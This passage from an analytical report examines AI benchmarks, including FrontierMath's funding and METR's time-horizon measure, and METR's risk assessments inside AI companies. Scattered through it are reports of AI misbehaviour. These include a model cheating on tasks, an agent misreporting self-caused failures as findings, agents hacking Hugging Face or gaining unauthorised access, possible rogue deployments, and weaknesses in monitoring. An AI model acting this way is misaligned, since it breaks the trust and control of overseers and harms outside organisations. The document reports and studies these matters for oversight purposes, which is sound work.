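The errors may have persisted partly because the problems were secret. Epoch kept them private to prevent contamination, so almost nobody outside Epoch and OpenAI could check them. If Epoch had published the problems, any mathematician who disagreed with an answer could have complained.

Epoch carried out the audit, and OpenAI paid for it. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a "FrontierMath Data Audit" among its 2026 projects for OpenAI but gives no amount. It's reasonable for OpenAI to pay for repairs to a test it owns, but it also competes on that test. Epoch's May notice didn't name the AI models that flagged possible errors. If they were mainly one company's models, the review could have favoured that company, because a model is more likely to flag a stored answer that differs from its own than one it matched by luck. The human review guards against false alarms,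 but not against errors that the models never flagged. The stable rankings suggest that any such bias was small.

### Was the sponsorship worth it?

Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic of claims that AI is close to human-level intelligence, told Fortune that OpenAI's presentation of o3 was "manipulative and disgraceful". He wanted OpenAI to disclose its arrangements with Epoch, how much of an advantage they had given it, and whether it had trained on the problems directly or indirectly. Epoch acknowledges in its notice on the benchmark that OpenAI has exclusive access to part of it, but it is much less clear whether this raised OpenAI's scores. Rivals have since done very well without such access. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected Tier 4, according to Digital Applied, so a high score doesn't require having seen the problems.

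Epoch defends the arrangement by saying that such a benchmark takes substantial resources and that it approached several potential funders before partnering with OpenAI. It also credits OpenAI with technical expertise and thinks that working with industry makes a benchmark more useful to the field. Without OpenAI's money, FrontierMath would probably have been smaller or come later, but it could likely still have been built. Philanthropists were already supporting Epoch's general work, and Schmidt Sciences later paid for the pilot of a successor, FrontierMath: Open Problems.

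Even if only OpenAI would have paid, that justifies taking the money and perhaps giving OpenAI some access, but not keeping the arrangement from the people who wrote the problems. Marcus's complaint is strongest about disclosure, where Epoch has largely conceded the point, and weakest as an explanation of why o3 scored well.

### Disclosure and later tests

Epoch has promised to disclose industry sponsorship and data access agreements, and to tell contributors about them before they take part. Its FrontierMath results now carry a notice about OpenAI's funding and access. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) repeats the notice beside its chart of the scores. Epoch also disclosed that xAI had paid it to test Grok 4 and given it computing credits. Epoch signed no non-disclosure agreement, kept control of what it published, and reported that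 Grok 4 scored 2% on Tier 4.

FrontierMath has little room left to measure progress. OpenAI reports a score of 98% on Tier 4 on its launch page for *GPT-6 Astra*. Epoch has moved on to unsolved problems, which have no answer key for a sponsor to hold. FrontierMath: Open Problems is one such test, though OpenAI paid for work on its verifier.

The list of funders shows no company payment for a newer test, which Epoch described in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 significant unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős. A model has $300 of computing per problem to prove or disprove it in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Epoch published the code and the problems, so others can repeat the test. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none.

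The result differs from the 98% on Tier 4 partly because the problems differ in difficulty and partly because the proofs are written in Lean, where a proof that takes 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing can take over a million lines. The test was also not wholly independent of OpenAI, because Epoch ran a pre-release version of Astra that only the company could supply.

Epoch has also tested models on its own staff's work, and its list of funders shows no company payment for that either. In the first round in October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks in areas such as graphic design, data centre research and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got roughly the context a new employee would, and one attempt per task without human help. The top two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria Epoch applies to its staff.

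In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn against reading this as 65% of the way to automation, because every output would have needed revision or been unusable. In one pilot experiment, Astra capped the tested models' output so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. None of the six met its standard for employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark scores, as Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

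No AI company owns these tasks, but Epoch chose them, set the standard and graded the results by hand, so its staff were judging whether AI could do their own jobs. They seem willing to admit when it can. Before publishing the October results, they dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step.

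## METR's time horizon and its use in policy debate

A score of 65% means different things on different tests, and benchmarks become less useful as models improve. METR tried to avoid both problems by measuring models in units of human working time. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person would need. METR plots these horizons against the models' release dates. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, called the result the most famous chart in AI and warned that it might soon be obsolete.

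### From human times to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) starts with 170 tasks. Some, such as picking the shell script out of a list of four files, take a person a few seconds. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes about an hour, and speeding up a tool for testing share trades by a factor of 30 takes about eight hours. A computer scores every task, so nobody has to judge the quality of the work.

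METR then timed people on the tasks, most of them outside professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average. They generally had the same instructions and tools as the models, and METR paid bonuses for success and speed. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no human times.

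Each model attempts each task about eight times, using software that lets it run programs and read the results. METR marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. It then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a human. METR chooses the h and β that best fit each model's passes and failures. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The parameter β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

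Suppose an invented model makes ten attempts at each of three tasks:

| Human time for the task | Passes in ten attempts (invented) | Curve with h = 2 hours and β = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 minutes | 8 | 80% |
| 2 hours | 5 | 50% |
| 8 hours | 2 | 20% |

This model has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 30 minutes. If its curve were steeper, with β = 2, the 80% horizon would be one hour. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β between about 0.8 and 1.

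A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The model's even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, not its chance on each one. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always passed about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

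### From an hour to more than a day

METR published its first results in March 2025, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. The best model had a horizon of about an hour. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, when GPT-2's was two seconds. In a later version of the paper, Kwa and colleagues added OpenAI's o3, at 110 minutes, and put the doubling time at 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240.

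In January 2026, METR moved to a larger set of tasks, which it called Time Horizon 1.1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the revised doubling times as 196 days for 2019–2025 (interval: 162 to 223) and 131 days since 2023 (107 to 161). The two intervals don't overlap, which suggests that growth sped up.

Models soon outgrew the larger task set too. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added in February, has a horizon of about 12 hours. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the first published figure was higher because a statistical mistake inflated recent models' horizons by up to 20%. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours and a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks.

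Kinniment and colleagues used new, harder tasks with checkable answers for their November 2026 report. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on these tasks, with horizons doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the best public model would reach a working month, or 167 hours, around September 2027. Kwa and colleagues' central estimate had been mid-2029, though they thought 2027 about as likely as not if the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 continued. The comparison is rough because the tasks have changed.

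The November report also included tasks that call for judgement, on which models did worse. METR's staff considered none of the model-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Why the intervals widen

METR calculates its confidence intervals by randomly resampling its tasks and attempts, allowing repeats, and refitting the curve thousands of times. When a model fails many long tasks, most draws give similar estimates of the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. When it passes nearly everything, the estimate depends on the few long tasks it fails, and it varies more because some draws leave most of those out.

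The Time Horizon 1.1 set had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, so the upper limit of 55 hours for Mythos Preview is an extrapolation. The range from 8.5 to 55 hours spans about 2.7 doublings, or roughly a year of progress at the rate METR estimated in January. The result shows that Mythos Preview was very capable, but not whether it was on the trend or well ahead of it.

The shape of the logistic curve can also distort the estimated horizon. Models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial, and the curve can fit those failures only by sloping more gently, which pushes the 50% point outwards. As an experiment, METR altered Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Although this could only improve the record, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

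A handful of tasks can matter just as much. About 15% of the set is public, and removing those tasks cuts Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to just over seven hours. Most of the difference comes from the model's high scores on a few public machine-learning problems. Opus 4.6 seems to be especially good at problems of that type. Contamination could also explain the scores, though Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

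The human times are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. The longest recorded times are likely to be long partly because someone was slow, so they probably overstate the tasks' true lengths and inflate the best models' 50% time horizons. Correcting for this might lower those horizons by around 30%, but METR couldn't rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

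As with Epoch's estimates of training compute, the growth rate is more reliable than any single figure. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human completion times through the whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3. But if METR gave its stronger testers the harder tasks, the doubling time could also be wrong, and ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check.

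Researchers also disagree about whether the trend is exponential. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits an S-shaped growth curve to METR's data and places recent models on its straight middle part, after which growth would slow. The paper still treats continued exponential growth as plausible. METR replies to this kind of argument that it has seen no sign of a slowdown, and that without one, tiny changes in the data produce very different estimates of where growth levels off. The results since February favour METR, because doublings have become quicker, whereas on the straight part of an S-shaped curve they should take longer and longer.

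### Whose hours, and what kind of work

Most of METR's tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR says it found similar exponential growth in other fields, but with very different time horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. So a policymaker can infer little from a 27-hour horizon in software about how models would do in other fields, such as law.

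Human time is also an imperfect measure of how hard a task is for a machine. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that some spatial puzzles are quick for people but hard for AI, while some tasks that take people an extremely long time take AI very little. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Extending a horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may have made some of the earlier growth look too impressive, but it can't explain growth since o3, whose horizon was already well past 30 minutes.

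The people METR timed were new to the code they worked on. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some real problems from one of METR's software projects and found that they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. One fix took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. The models' results fitted the contractors' times, but were worse than the maintainers' times would have predicted. By that ratio, an eight-hour horizon corresponds to about half an hour to an hour and a half of work for an experienced insider, although the comparison rests on only a few problems. METR acknowledges this difference and suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer.

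A bias in the opposite direction makes METR's time horizons too short. METR averages only the successful human attempts, and people who succeed at a hard task tend to be quick. ErnestScribbler found that counting the failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28–47%.

The most serious objection is that the tasks are too tidy, and Transformer's *Against the METR graph* makes a version of it. The tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, they rarely penalize a single mistake, and nobody else changes the files while the model works. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness. Models did worse on the messier tasks, but improved at a similar rate on the messier and tidier ones. This only partly answers the objection, because even the messiest tasks had to be scorable by a computer. METR later found that performance dropped substantially when it judged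 the models' work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap using figures that OpenAI and Google have published about AI use inside the companies. An extrapolation of METR's trend gave the best models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours in September 2026, 133 times OpenAI's own estimate, which works out at about 12 minutes. The 26.7 hours comes from converting a different index of benchmark scores into time horizons, not from a METR measurement. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was only a little over an hour, and two more doublings by September would have brought it to four or five hours. That is still more than 20 times OpenAI's figure, so Naam is right that the gap is large, even if 133 exaggerates it.

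### The developer trial

METR had found signs of the same gap a year earlier. Its 2025 randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, had 16 developers complete 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI use for each task. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

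Many of the developers in the trial used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which METR had just credited with a time horizon of about an hour. The two results are compatible because the time horizon measures whether a model can finish a self-contained task on its own, while the trial measured whether a person finishes sooner with a model's help. These developers were experts in their own code, like the maintainers who easily beat METR's contractors, so they had less to gain. They also had to check the AI's work and bring it up to their projects' standards, which takes time that automatic tests don't measure.

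METR repeated the trial with newer models and found that AI now speeds developers up, according to its progress report for December 2025 to February 2026. But METR no longer trusts the trial's design. Some developers refused to take part, or held back particular tasks, because they expected AI to make the work much faster and didn't want to risk having to do it without AI. The trial therefore lost many of the tasks on which AI helps most, and the true speed-up was probably larger than the measured one. Many developers also now run several AI agents at once, so the time spent on one task is no longer very informative.

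The 19% slowdown is a sound result for early 2025, but it no longer describes current tools. The developers' misjudgment of their own speed may be the more lasting finding, because companies and governments still rely heavily on surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

### Who used the graph, and how carefully

The graph reaches governments most clearly through the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence written for policymakers by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policy readers, calls the graph a key reference for the report. The report's second edition, published in February 2026, said that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. This claim is more careful than most uses of the graph because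 it covers only some tasks in one field and appears to use the 80% horizon. GPT-5's horizon was 25 minutes at 80% and over two hours at 50%, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. The word "reliably" is still generous, since a system fails one time in five at the 80% horizon.

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 use training compute rather than time horizons. Time horizons would track ability better, but they would be awkward to use as a legal threshold. A model's horizon, unlike its training compute, is unknown until someone tests the finished model, and a regulator could hardly enforce a 24-hour limit on a model whose estimated horizon ranges from 8.5 to 55 hours.

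METR has direct contact with officials. It belongs to a consortium run by the US standards agency NIST and to a cybersecurity task force in California, works with the UK AI Security Institute, and gives technical help to the European AI Office. These ties show that governments want METR's expertise, but they don't show that any government made a decision because of its time horizon graph.

Forecasters have relied on METR's time horizon much more openly. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer. *AI 2027* went further than METR by assuming that each doubling would take less time than the one before. A commenter in tdo's discussion read its curve as predicting an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, had an 80% horizon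 of only a little over an hour. Doublings did speed up, as the forecast predicted, but its curve rose faster than the measured horizons. *AI 2027* had assumed even faster growth than the recent trend, in which Kwa and colleagues had said they had little confidence because it was based on seven models.

Others used the graph to revise their own forecasts. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had thought horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025. When they didn't, he concluded that progress was perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate, with no very large jumps. In early 2026, a METR researcher had to revise her forecasts upward instead. She wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and that her month-old forecasts already felt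 much too conservative.

News reports have been less precise about what METR measured. Coast FM reported in *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) that AI was getting "twice as good" roughly every seven months. The narrower finding was that the length of software tasks that AI could complete was doubling, and according to Fithian's analysis, a doubling doesn't represent a fixed amount of progress. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, noted that people had often misinterpreted the original graph, but in the same story gave its doubling time as four months instead of seven.

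### What METR needed from companies

METR can do most of this work without anyone's permission. It writes the tasks, pays to have people timed on them, and can test released models as any customer would. The developer trial needed willing programmers and tools already on sale. METR has also published its analysis code and data, so outsiders such as ErnestScribbler could redo the calculations. By contrast, METR's November assessment of research inside Anthropic relied largely on evidence that isn't public.

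Testing a model before release requires the company's help. METR had early access to GPT-5, and OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about the model. METR's progress report for that summer says these answers made it more confident that its measurements weren't misleading. An automated review of GPT-5's reasoning suggested that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and found that it had cheated on many tasks. Both would be much harder to establish from the model's answers alone. The estimate for an early version of Mythos Preview must have depended on Anthropic in a similar way.

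Companies have also given METR free tokens to run models. This is more valuable for long tasks, because a model may process a lot of text on each attempt and METR repeats every task several times. METR could pay for the same access to a public model, but an answer to its question about Opus 4.6's training data had to come from Anthropic.

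## METR's assessments inside AI companies

METR needs much more than early access to a model to check a company's account of its own risks. Companies have given METR more of this help since 2023, but they still decide what confidential information it can publish, and readers can check only a small part of METR's most detailed assessment.

### From informal pilots to regular tests

METR began as ARC Evals, a team inside the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. In 2023 the team piloted tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude under confidentiality agreements. To judge reliably how dangerous the launched version of GPT-4 was, the team would have needed access to that version and the ability to train the model further, but it had neither.

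The team became a separate organisation in December 2023. METR later clarified that the pilots were not audits and that it had no formal arrangements for access. It had no official oversight role, and the confidentiality agreements limited what it could say. Its staff worried that people thought METR officially oversaw all the leading companies and would speak up if it saw anything alarming.

Tests before release have since become more regular. METR (2025) assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its November launch. It published summaries of similar tests of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. METR also advised OpenAI on safety experiments for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download.

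METR argued in January 2025 that testing models before public release was not an adequate way to manage risk, because a model can be dangerous before it is released. If a company's staff use a new model for two months before launch, with access to the company's code and computers, a test in the final week comes too late to reduce that risk. In November 2025, METR announced plans to assess the risk of losing control of AI at each company as a whole, rather than one model at a time, and to combine the results into a public assessment of the industry.

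### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

By then METR had reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company explains how dangerous it thinks its models are and why. In that report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe.

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, a draft critique by an internal team, and sample data from its earlier tests. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm and interviewed key employees. Its questions included how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitoring and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.

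METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4 could in theory reason towards harmful ends "instinctually", without writing down anything that the tests would detect, though METR thought this unlikely. An earlier version of the review listed six significant problems and 17 minor ones. The published version listed three significant problems and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had revised its report in response. METR also said publicly that Anthropic's redactions, which were small and marked in the text, were justified.

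For many claims, METR had to trust that Anthropic was answering in good faith. METR acknowledged that its methods would not work against a company trying to game the review.

In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed another sabotage report, this one on Claude Opus 4.6. It again had an unredacted copy, and it thought that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly. In May, it was much more critical of Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development.

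Part of Anthropic's evidence was an internal survey about how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey gave little information about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Its argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially, and dangerously, well before automating it completely.

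METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since Opus 4.6's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. It would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. The lack of reports is weak evidence, since a company that had automated part of its research might not announce it.

METR expected Anthropic to correct the public report, and wrote an updated review that reflected the expected corrections. It published both versions of the review and recommended the original, which kept its criticism on the record. But METR scrutinized Anthropic's secrecy less closely than it had in 2025. The report relied substantially on evidence Anthropic hadn't published, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

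In October, Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed a section on misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's August report. This was a lighter exercise, based on a single internal document. Their best guess was that the risk as of July was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

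METR has repeatedly agreed with Anthropic's conclusions, but its reasons have changed. In 2025 it thought Anthropic's evidence was good enough to support the conclusion. In May and October 2026 it thought the evidence was inadequate and agreed largely because the models weren't yet capable of doing much worse, a reason that will stop applying as they improve.

### Four companies, and the option to leave

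The Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 was METR's first attempt at assessing several companies together. From 16 February to 16 March, METR studied the internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and asked whether AI agents working inside these companies might deliberately cause harm. It looked at what harmful actions the agents could take, why they might try, and whether they would have the opportunity.

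METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people knowing. This is more worrying than any conclusion in the reviews of Anthropic's reports, although METR had not seen the agents start one.

METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public evidence METR could use in the public report. They could have withdrawn silently before that, but all four stayed. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted.

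The option to leave silently could distort later reports more than this one. If METR started with five companies and the one with the weakest monitoring dropped out, readers would see a report on the other four, with no sign that a company had left, and the industry would look safer than it is. But some companies might refuse to start if they couldn't leave quietly, and readers would have learned much less about the industry from a pilot with one or two participants.

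METR left out some unflattering claims and also avoided comparing the companies with one another. The lack of comparisons was probably the greater loss for readers. A regulator deciding where to look first would want to know which company had the weakest safeguards, and that company had less reason to improve because the public report didn't identify it.

### Investigating incidents

METR also investigates incidents after they happen. In July 2026 it set out which questions an outside investigation of misbehaving AI agents should answer, what access investigators might need and how they should share their findings. In August it published a brief investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Its scope was the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, which outsiders could hardly study without records from OpenAI.

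Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that the investigators had tried to publish as much of the underlying evidence as they could, given their limited time and redactions to protect intellectual property. She thinks a careful reader of the report can interpret the incident about as well as she can. METR described its methods in an appendix but didn't publish its prompts or code, so others can't fully repeat the analysis.

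METR's president drew on the investigation at a Senate hearing on 30 September, discussing the incident and similar patterns across the industry. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026) told the senators that policymakers needed reliable facts about what people had observed AI systems doing. The hearing shows that Congress wanted to hear from METR, but not that the testimony changed any law.

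In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff assembling transcripts for METR in August noticed a set that the search had missed and found a fourth incident in it. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

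METR's involvement helped reveal an incident before METR had analysed anything. Anthropic might have found the missing transcripts anyway, but the upcoming outside review gave staff a reason to check that the collection was complete.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

In its most detailed assessment, METR examined whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any change was due to AI. METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. For most of that time, Anthropic had not yet announced the arrangement that gives METR employee-like access.

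METR's team amounted to about two and a half full-time people and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It also reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR received scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to try those models itself. Anthropic could also decline individual requests. METR therefore relied mainly on the company's own measurements, though it could question the researchers who understood them.

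Most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very uncertain about this estimate, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is an Anthropic version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR compared how fast this number rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

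METR could date each model by the day it became available to most Anthropic employees. Release dates can mislead because a company that starts releasing models two months after finishing them, instead of six, will seem to progress faster even if its research hasn't sped up. Internal dates also let METR include models that Anthropic never released.

Other ways of analysing the same data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. The increase of 10% at the low end would hardly count as an acceleration, so the result depends a good deal on the method. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. It offered two explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate the recent improvement and weaken METR's conclusion. Alternatively, Anthropic's models might be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals, which would leave the conclusion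 intact.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the rate of improvement has doubled, that means AI added about 80% of the old rate and other causes added about 20%. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause, which fits Kaplan's later statement that better algorithms had driven most of the recent gains. Kaplan works for Anthropic, though, so the two findings aren't independent.

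METR understood that AI at Anthropic couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the central parts of model training without people, but researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it soon might. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that METR had found no bottlenecks, such as limited computing power or data, holding back the company's progress. If that's right, AI's help with research could start to compound.

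The benchmarks cover only work that a computer or a language model can grade, and METR was unsure how well faster progress on them carries over to messier work. Anthropic's benchmarks also have fewer and fewer questions that are still hard, which makes recent differences harder to measure. METR's public case is good evidence that Anthropic had sped up, but much weaker evidence of how much.

### The public report and the private one

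METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic reported a significant speed-up from AI, but put it below a factor of two. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but acknowledged that the true overall figure could plausibly exceed two.

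Brinsa reports that METR used the private figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one leading indicator. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two". Chan and Huamani reported that, more generally, METR thought the public report understated the acceleration.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates. Anthropic's public sentence was defensible as a best guess, but it sounded more certain and more reassuring than the private one. No outsider could have noticed this without seeing both. It also helps explain why METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

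### What Anthropic removed

METR could list but not describe the redacted evidence, which included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. A reader would want these to check the claim that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

METR said that much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both organisations were unsure how to read it, so other experts might well have reached a different conclusion if they had seen it. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

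Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could help other developers move faster. That is a serious reason, since a detailed account of how to double the rate of AI progress would be useful to every competitor, including careless ones. But the account would also be commercially valuable, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, so outsiders can't tell how many of the redactions it would have made for safety alone.

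Midway through the exercise, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between improving its models' capabilities and making them safe. METR hadn't yet reached a conclusion on this, so the company wasn't suppressing a known result. But in September Anthropic had begun publishing its own figures on how it uses computing, and an outside check would have made such figures more credible.

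The formal terms of each assessment are a poor guide to how much readers get to see.

| METR's work in 2026 | What the company could do | What it removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier Risk Report, May | Approve the use of non-public evidence, or withdraw silently | Nothing further that was important, except where noted |
| Misalignment review, October | Veto publication or redact any part | Nothing |
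| Acceleration assessment, November | Redact non-public information | Most of the key evidence |

Anthropic had more formal power over the October review than over the November assessment, but most of the October review only gave an opinion on the argument in one document. The November team saw the numbers that Anthropic most wanted to keep from its competitors. As METR gets deeper access, companies will probably redact more, even if its contract terms improve.

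Companies' redaction rights are much easier to accept because METR, under the approach it published in October, can disclose whether a company has used them and whether any findings depend significantly on the missing information. If METR couldn't disclose this, readers of the November report might have thought the benchmark analysis was its whole case.

### How much of a check is METR?

Critics questioned METR's independence from the beginning, partly because of social ties. Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million in grants to METR's parent organisation in 2022, when Holden Karnofsky was Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic and the sister of its chief executive. This connection is indirect, and nobody has shown that it changed any of METR's findings, but it does show how closely funders, evaluators and companies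 are connected.

Jobs are a more direct concern. An evaluator who hoped to work at Anthropic would have had a reason to be lenient when planning or carrying out the November assessment. One member of the team had discussed a role there and declined an offer. METR disclosed this, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed that person's work. That is a reasonable way to handle one case, but disclosure can't cover people who would like such a job and haven't yet applied.

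METR's small size also limits its assessments. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks is about half a year of one person's work, which isn't much for judging how an entire company does research. In an earlier argument about outside audits, an Anthropic employee doubted that any third party could carry out a strong one. A METR staff member replied that companies' reluctance to share access was a bigger obstacle than METR's capacity, especially for lighter work such as watching how a company follows its own procedures.

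METR's work since then mostly supports that reply. In three weeks, one METR employee found new weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring of its agents. At OpenAI, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found several more in the same time. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its live systems, but METR hasn't verified this. A small team can find particular faults quickly but is much less able to establish that there are no others.

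The most serious problem is that companies can take the access away. METR noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. So far, criticism doesn't seem to have harmed it much. Three months after METR published its harshest review of an Anthropic report, METR's staff began the eleven-week assessment. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly named METR as a suitable embedded evaluator. That endorsement makes dropping METR more embarrassing for Anthropic, but the company still chooses who inspects it.

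Anthropic defines independence first in financial terms, and METR does well by that measure because it takes no payment from the companies it assesses. This is a good answer to the worry that METR might soften its findings to keep a customer, but not to the worry that it might do so to keep its access, which it values more than a fee.

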